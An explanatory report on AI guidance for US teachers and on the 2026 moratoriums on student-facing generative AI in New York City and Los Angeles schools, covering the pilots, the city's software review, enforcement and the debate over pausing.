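Written guidance was also less common in poorer schools. In 2023–24, 13 percent of principals in the highest-poverty schools reported any guidance on AI, roughly half the share in the lowest-poverty schools, according to Education Week. This is particularly unfortunate because, among teachers who planned lessons with AI, those in poor schools tended to do so more often.

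A single training session may not help much either. One state official told Harrison and colleagues that getting teachers from understanding a tool to using it well was "taking so much time". State agencies also compete with software companies, which have more staff and money to train teachers on their own products. Company trainers can show teachers how to use a product, but they have little reason to explain when not to use it.

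### Whether guidance changes what teachers do

Nobody seems to have run a trial to test whether official guidance makes teachers use AI more carefully. Justin Reich, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies AI in schools, told Chalkbeat that there was "no evidence-based policy". His remark was mainly about cheating and learning, but it appears to be true of teachers' own use too.

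The surveys give only limited evidence of how teachers respond to guidance. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 69 percent of teachers with formal guidance on making student materials said it encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51 percent of those with informal guidance. These figures describe the content of the guidance and don't show whether teachers acted on it. If they did, more formal guidance might lead to more use of AI, with or without more checking. Gallup's earlier survey found greater time savings among AI users in schools with an AI policy, but those schools may also offer more training or better software.

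The English trial of ChatGPT for lesson planning can't answer the question either, because it tested the tool and its guide together. A better test would give every teacher the same tool and randomly choose which schools also get a one-page set of rules and an hour's practice in applying them. Researchers could then count how often teachers typed in a student's name, and plant a few errors in generated worksheets to see which teachers caught them.

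A cheaper study could use Ohio, where all districts had to adopt a policy by the same month, while districts in many other states faced no such deadline. A platform with teachers in both groups could compare how often names and diagnoses appeared in their messages before and after the deadline. Other changes in Ohio's districts might affect the results, and the study would miss teachers who switched to personal accounts to avoid the rules.

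### The argument over loose guidance

State officials have a reasonable defense of vague guidance. One told Harrison and colleagues that the agency had kept its guidance general because "in six months, everything that I'm saying now could be obsolete." Some states deliberately waited and asked schools what they needed first. Others, including North Carolina and Oregon, treat their guidance as a document they can keep revising. In *Which States Require Schools to Have AI Policies?*, Bushweller (2025) likewise says that a policy approved one year will probably need updating the next.

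Early advice about technology can also be wrong and persist for years. Schools long taught students to judge a website by its own features, such as its domain name or its "about" page. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford later found that professional fact-checkers instead quickly left an unfamiliar site and looked up what others said about it. AI detectors nearly became a similar mistake. If a state had ordered every teacher in 2023 to run essays through one, the order would have led to false accusations, and the state might have had trouble withdrawing it once districts had bought the software and written it into their discipline codes.

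Teachers can't wait for official guidance. A teacher with 30 essays to return on Friday has to decide whether to use AI on them, and if nobody advises her, she'll decide alone or copy a colleague. Harrison and colleagues argue that "state inaction is not neutral", because richer districts can hire consultants and write policies while poorer ones depend on what software companies tell them. GovTech's *New York Schools Need Statewide AI Guidelines* (2026), an opinion article, warns that hundreds of separate decisions could become hundreds of different practices that are hard to change. New York was one of the 13 states that still had no published AI resources for educators in September.

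Both sides are right about different rules. New evidence is unlikely to show that teachers should paste diagnoses into personal accounts or let a chatbot choose a child's placement, so states and districts can be firm about those rules now. How much help a chatbot should give a 14-year-old with algebra is much less certain, and experiments have produced conflicting results. Advice on questions like that should be dated, cite whatever evidence exists and state how limited it is. Reich complained that state guidance includes few citations. Adding them would take little work and would let teachers see which advice is based on a trial and which is a best guess.

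## How New York City and Los Angeles moved from guidance to a pause on student use

In March 2026 New York City published guidance that let students use AI with caution. By September the city had decided to bar students below ninth grade from using generative AI at school for a year, and Los Angeles announced a pause for students of every age on the same day. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and later reversed those decisions. Another quiet reversal looks less likely because organized groups of parents and teachers demanded the restrictions this time.

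### The traffic-light guidance

The March guidance sorted uses of AI by color. Prohibited "red" uses included discipline, promotion, placement in advanced classes, IEPs, counseling and surveillance (Government Technology, *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*). "Green" uses included brainstorming lesson ideas, scheduling and drafting routine messages. "Yellow" uses called for caution. For example, a school could use AI to translate an important letter to parents, but the AI translation could not be the final draft (Fordham, 2026, *New guidance released on what AI can and can not do*).

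The city also put students' use of AI for "research, exploration, and creative projects" in the yellow category, which left the hardest decisions to principals and teachers. A fifth-grade teacher who wanted her class to research volcanoes with a chatbot knew only that she should be careful. Officials were still writing separate advice for elementary, middle and high schools and a guide to designing lessons in which AI supports students' thinking instead of replacing it. They planned to publish a fuller "playbook" in June.

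New York City Public Schools (2026) invited comments on the guidance until May 8. It said it had written the guidance in "close partnership" with several advisory groups, including one on data privacy. But Chalkbeat reporter Walsh (2026) noted in a correction that the privacy group had advised on earlier data policies, not on the wording of the AI guidance. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint in *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education’s AI Guidance* (2026).

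### The campaign for a moratorium

More than 1,500 parents, educators and advocates had signed a petition for a pause by the day the guidance came out. They cited the city's admission in the document that the long-term effects on children "are not fully understood". Mayor Zohran Mamdani defended the guidance as "a clear, comprehensive framework".

The AI Moratorium Coalition, which parents, teachers and students had formed the previous fall, wanted a two-year pause. Its supporters and some of the mayor's political allies rallied near City Hall on April 16. Brad Lander, a former city comptroller, compared letting AI do schoolwork to sending a robot to the gym, according to Politico's *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026). Kaliris Salas-Ramirez, an East Harlem parent, pointed out that the mayor controls the city's schools and could stop the June plan himself.

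That month the city also shelved its plan for a high school focused on AI, as The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026) reports. Separately, more than 250 doctors, specialists in child development and campaign groups asked for a five-year pause on generative AI in every grade, according to Fortune (2026).

The campaigners also complained that parents couldn't find out which AI products schools were using. According to the Parent Coalition, officials had refused to name the products even to the chancellor's own AI working group, citing nondisclosure agreements with the companies. In the National Education Policy Center's *Schools Don't Need an AI Plan. They Need a Teacher Support Plan*, the writer Tim Requarth describes learning that his son had an AI reading tutor when the boy mentioned somebody called Amira over dinner.

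The city may not have had a complete answer. In May the state comptroller found that the school system "does not have a clear understanding" of the student data it collects, according to Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026). Government Technology's *State Audit Finds Major Data Privacy Issues at NYC Schools* reports that the school system also didn't keep a full list of the applications its schools used.

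In June the city delayed its playbook, and Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the March draft had "missed the mark". The district then paused software purchases over the summer, Mills Rodrigo reports. The pause gave officials some time, but it can't stop teachers from using free tools or companies from adding AI to software that schools already have.

A majority of the City Council had also endorsed a pause by then, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban* (Hidalgo, 2026), an analysis for the civic technology group BetaNYC. Hidalgo concludes that parents forced the city to act, which is probably right, because the research on children and AI changed far less between March and September than the politics did.

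### New York's rules for 2026–27

Mamdani and Samuels announced the moratorium on September 2, eight days before classes began. It covers student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the school system (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The city makes exceptions for assistive technology, English learners and career programs such as computer science.

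High school students get limited access and have to take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its risks. The city prohibits chatbots that offer emotional support, known as companion chatbots, in every grade. Hidalgo reports that it also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for all students. Any high school can apply to join one of five pilots, and each student may take part in only one.

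| Pilot | What students do | Expected use per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Explain their reasoning in mathematics and get step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practice with a text or video their teacher has chosen | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use apps made for a particular assignment and examine the output for bias | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term |
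| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI solutions to problems in their community | One period a week for a semester |

These figures come from New York City Public Schools. The one for Brisk doesn't quite match the use the city expects, which is one or two sessions a week of 10 to 15 minutes each, or 10 to 30 minutes a week in total. A school trying to stay within the limit would need to know which figure applies.

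The city has capped the pilots at 50,000 students, about one in six of those in high school, but they will probably be smaller because each school can include no more than five classes. With 30 students in a class, that is 150 per school, so more than 330 high schools would have to join to reach the cap.

Teachers may still use city-approved AI tools to plan lessons and handle routine tasks. They may not use AI for grading, monitoring behavior or making decisions about students, such as placement and promotion. Samuels said the rules for teachers hadn't changed (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*).

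The current wording on IEPs is less clear than it was in March, when the city listed developing them as a prohibited use. Under the September policy, "qualified professionals" develop all special education documents. A teacher who drafts an IEP with a chatbot and then edits it might think she is following this rule. If the March ban still applies, as Samuels's remark implies, she is mistaken, and the city could prevent the misunderstanding by restoring the March wording.

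Staff also can't accept gifts from software companies, including free software that normally costs money. The city seems to have added this rule later, since an earlier version of the policy page doesn't include it. A tool that is free for everybody probably doesn't count as a gift, but it still needs the city's approval.

### Two pilots in which teachers make the tool

Playlab and Brisk Teaching are no-code tools. One of the city's criteria for choosing the pilots was that an application should teach teachers to create their own student-facing AI for their students' needs. So the city, whose restrictions are the best known in the country, has deliberately kept a place for chatbots that teachers configure.

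On Playlab, a teacher writes the instructions for an app, as the college educators in the *EduWild* collection did. In the pilot, she would make the app for one assignment. A history teacher might build one that argues for one side of a treaty negotiation, then have students look for what it left out. With Brisk, the teacher starts from a text or video, sets the objectives and limits, and gives students an activity in Brisk Boost, the part of the product for students. Playlab probably suits a teacher who wants to design something unusual, while Brisk takes less work because a teacher using it already has the material.

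Keeping these tools makes sense because instructor-designed AI raised exam scores in the trial across 19 universities. But the city approves the platform, and each teacher writes different instructions for the apps built on it. A trained educator has to supervise the students, yet the published policy doesn't require anyone to check an app before a class uses it. People who build chatbots rarely test them for misuse, so a supervised lesson could be the first time anybody tries to get the app to write the essay. With only two Playlab assignments a term, it would be reasonable to ask a teacher to spend ten minutes trying to misuse each app, or to have a colleague do it.

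### How the city reviews software

Any tool that handles student data has to pass a review called Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA). The main steps appear in the New York City Department of Education's *Data Privacy and Security Compliance Process*.

Suppose a teacher finds a free website that turns a reading passage into a quiz and saves each student's score. She first logs in to the city's ed tech portal to see whether the site is already approved. If it isn't, she has to persuade her principal to request approval, because only principals, superintendents and central executives can do so.

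The company must then sign an agreement to follow federal and state privacy law. The company lists every piece of data it needs and explains how it will train its staff, supervise subcontractors, report a breach and delete the data at the end. The city publishes the company's answers to a set of questions for parents.

The company then has up to 30 days to fill in a security questionnaire, and the district's technology staff assess the answers. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation separately reviews how cloud-based software stores data and controls access to it. The teacher can't use the site with her students during this process. In 2023 an official told Chalkbeat that it could take months.

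A review like this is good at catching companies that sell student data or have no plan for deleting it. But it poorly suits how teachers adopt no-code tools, because a teacher with an idea on Sunday evening won't wait until spring to try it. It suits apps that teachers vibe-code themselves even less, because there is no software company to sign the agreement, only a hosting service that may know nothing about the app.

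ERMA also checks only privacy and security. The city acknowledges that ERMA doesn't yet cover bias, fairness or whether a tool helps students learn. A product that wrote harsher behavior plans for students with Black-coded names could pass, and so could an AI tutor that gave away every answer.

Critics doubt that ERMA protects privacy either. The Parent Coalition calls it a series of boxes for companies to tick and blames it for not preventing breaches that exposed the data of more than a million students. The coalition was campaigning for a moratorium at the time, and no review can prevent every breach. But the state audit gives some independent support to the complaint that the city wasn't keeping proper track.

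In September the city promised a review of all its classroom technology, which would consider evidence of learning and bar anything that isn't "mission-critical". It chose the five pilots before that review existed. Officials did look for products in which "the student does their own thinking", but students may not use a product the way it was designed to be used.

### The difficulty of enforcing the moratorium

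The city said it would switch off the AI features in 38 programs schools already used, and drop any program whose AI it couldn't disable. Officials named Amira and products from the publisher HMH as examples but didn't release the list. They had also admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

There are probably more than 38. Samuels told a local radio station that companies keep adding AI to existing software through updates and "absolutely must communicate that to us". A program could pass the review in August and gain a chatbot in October. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, calls a real ban "very difficult" for this reason. Google's decision to keep its AI tools off by default for school students should help once it takes effect, but the city would need the same from dozens of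 smaller companies.

Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, wanted officials to "start at the source" instead of leaving individual educators to work out whether their software complied. His objection is a good one, because a third-grade teacher can't be expected to notice overnight changes to a reading program. The city can use its contracts to require notice of new AI features and withhold payment from companies that don't give it.

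The moratorium does even less about homework. Officials have said students who cheat with AI should face the same consequences as for plagiarism, from a meeting with parents to suspension. Samuels has promised clearer "detection mechanisms". Teachers told Gould that cheating with AI is widespread but hard to prove, and software that claims to detect AI writing won't solve that.

### The pause in Los Angeles

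Los Angeles Unified announced its own one-year moratorium a few hours after New York did, at a meeting of its committee on generative AI. The moratorium covers all of the district's roughly 378,000 students. The decision surprised some district officials, and parents who had come to demand a pause rewrote their speeches at the meeting to express thanks.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
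| Students under the pause | 2-K to eighth grade | All grades |
| What it covers | Classroom software with student-facing generative AI | Generative AI on district devices |
| High school | Five pilots, AI lessons and career programs | Included in the pause |
| Length | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |

Los Angeles had already limited screen time by grade, ended device use in kindergarten and first grade, and stopped students from choosing their own YouTube videos. Its 2023 rules had allowed supervised AI use from age 13, and the pause suspends part of that. Ross, who advises schools on using AI, writes in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* (2026) that the district still intends to teach students about the technology.

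The Los Angeles rule is simpler to explain because teachers don't have to work out whether their classes qualify for an exception. But it most affects students without their own devices, as did the district's first block, a problem that Alberto Carvalho, then the superintendent, raised in 2023. Without pilots like New York's, the district will also learn less about whether guided use helps older students.

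### Campaigns in other places

Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios. Seven states, both Republican and Democratic according to Klein, passed laws on school devices and digital tools in their latest legislative sessions. Utah's law restricts adults as well as students by forbidding schools to grade work with AI.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association, a union with 117,000 members, is campaigning for a moratorium on all student-facing generative AI from preschool to 12th grade. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* gives local branches model resolutions for school committees, letters requesting information about AI products, and contract language to bargain for. The toolkit includes materials from a local union in Somerville, which wants to pause all use of generative AI, including by staff,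 until it has agreed on contract terms and student policies.

The union also worries about jobs, workloads and who owns teachers' materials. That gives it a reason to oppose AI regardless of how it affects students, though it doesn't make its concerns about students wrong. Teachers' unions don't all agree about AI. The American Federation of Teachers has set up a training academy with the same kind of companies that the Massachusetts union wants to keep out of classrooms.

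### What a pause can and can't achieve

Supporters of a pause think companies should have to show that a product helps children before schools use it. This is reasonable for the early grades, where there is the least evidence. New York also has its own reason to wait, because it doesn't yet have a review process for distinguishing good AI tutors from bad ones.

The most common objection to a pause is that students will carry on using AI at home. Ross argues that schools should teach them to control their own use, since no district can control their phones. Requarth argues instead that because AI is everywhere else, schools should be what the educator Andrew Cantarutti calls "walled gardens", where children build up their attention and reasoning without it. He also wants the city to spend as much on helping teachers redesign their lessons as on AI products.

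Requarth's answer is convincing for classwork. A nine-year-old who writes a paragraph by hand at school gets the practice, whatever she does at home. The answer is much less convincing for a tenth grader's take-home essay, which the Los Angeles pause doesn't affect. To address that, teachers would have to move more writing into class or ask students to explain their work aloud, and they could do either without a moratorium.

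Opponents also worry about AI literacy, meaning an understanding of what AI does and when to rely on it. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that children from richer families would learn to use AI anyway while "the poor kids in New York City" would suffer. Requarth accepts that students should learn about AI but compares this to driver's education, which doesn't require a car in every lesson. The Massachusetts union rejects teaching AI literacy at all, calling it a "Trojan Horse" for the companies.

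Brizard's argument is stronger for a 16-year-old than for a seven-year-old. Chatbots take little skill to start using, and the one a second grader learned would be long out of date by the time she left school. The habit of checking an answer lasts, and a teacher can practice it with a class using a printed chatbot reply and a library book. Older students need more than that. New York's two lessons total 90 minutes a year, which is enough to explain hallucinations but not to practice catching them in several subjects. Hidalgo notes that the city announced no AI lessons below high school, although many middle school students already use chatbots at home.

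A third worry is that some students will lose help they were getting. The city's exceptions cover students whose IEPs include assistive technology and students who are learning English, but they don't clearly cover a second grader who reads slowly, has no diagnosis and used to practice reading aloud with Amira. Supporters of the pause would answer that she needs time with an adult, and most parents would probably agree, but removing the tutor doesn't automatically give the school another adult. How much she loses depends on how well the tutor worked, which the city never checked.

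Some campaigners think the city didn't go far enough. Kelly Clancy, who founded a parents' group that is wary of AI, called the high school pilots a "gift" to the technology industry. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, wants the pause to include high schools because teenagers may turn to chatbots for therapy. New York's ban on companion chatbots partly addresses her concern, but students can also confide in chatbots designed for homework.

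The pilots are also the city's best chance to learn from the year. A Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, union partners and others will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027, before the school year ends. The city says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan". If it accepts the keenest schools, any improvement could be due to their teachers' enthusiasm rather than the AI. It could instead choose by lottery among the schools that apply, then compare the exam results of those chosen with those of the rest. With only 15 or 20 minutes of use a week, the effects would probably be small, so the comparison would need many schools.

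The city will learn less from the moratorium itself, because officials didn't know how much younger students were using AI before, so they can't easily measure what changed when that use stopped.

### Why the rules are stricter for students than for teachers

Both districts have stopped most students from using generative AI at school. New York's teachers can still use it for planning much as before, and the Los Angeles pause applies only to students. The different treatment is partly because students are in school to learn, not to work efficiently. A student who has AI complete a fractions worksheet may never learn fractions, a risk that doesn't arise when a teacher has AI write the worksheet. Samuels said in March that AI could make teachers more efficient and give them more time to support students.

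An adult can also reject a bad answer, or decide not to use a product that a child would simply be given. Student use is easier to restrict, because a district can switch off a feature on student laptops but would struggle to stop a teacher from planning at home on her own account. About six in ten US teachers already use AI for work, so a ban on planning with it would have taken a tool away from many employees, while the parents' campaign was mostly about children's use.

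Because the moratorium restricts students more than staff, it leaves some risks almost unchanged. Teachers can still hand out a one-sided lesson that AI wrote or paste a child's file into a personal account. New York forbids using personal accounts this way, but the moratorium doesn't make it less likely. The AI Moratorium Coalition has criticized the city for restricting staff so little. A ban on using AI to plan lessons would be hard to justify when a trial in England found that ChatGPT cut planning time by almost a third. It would be more useful to publish the list of approved tools, so that teachers and parents could check it, and to test those tools for bias before the moratorium ends.
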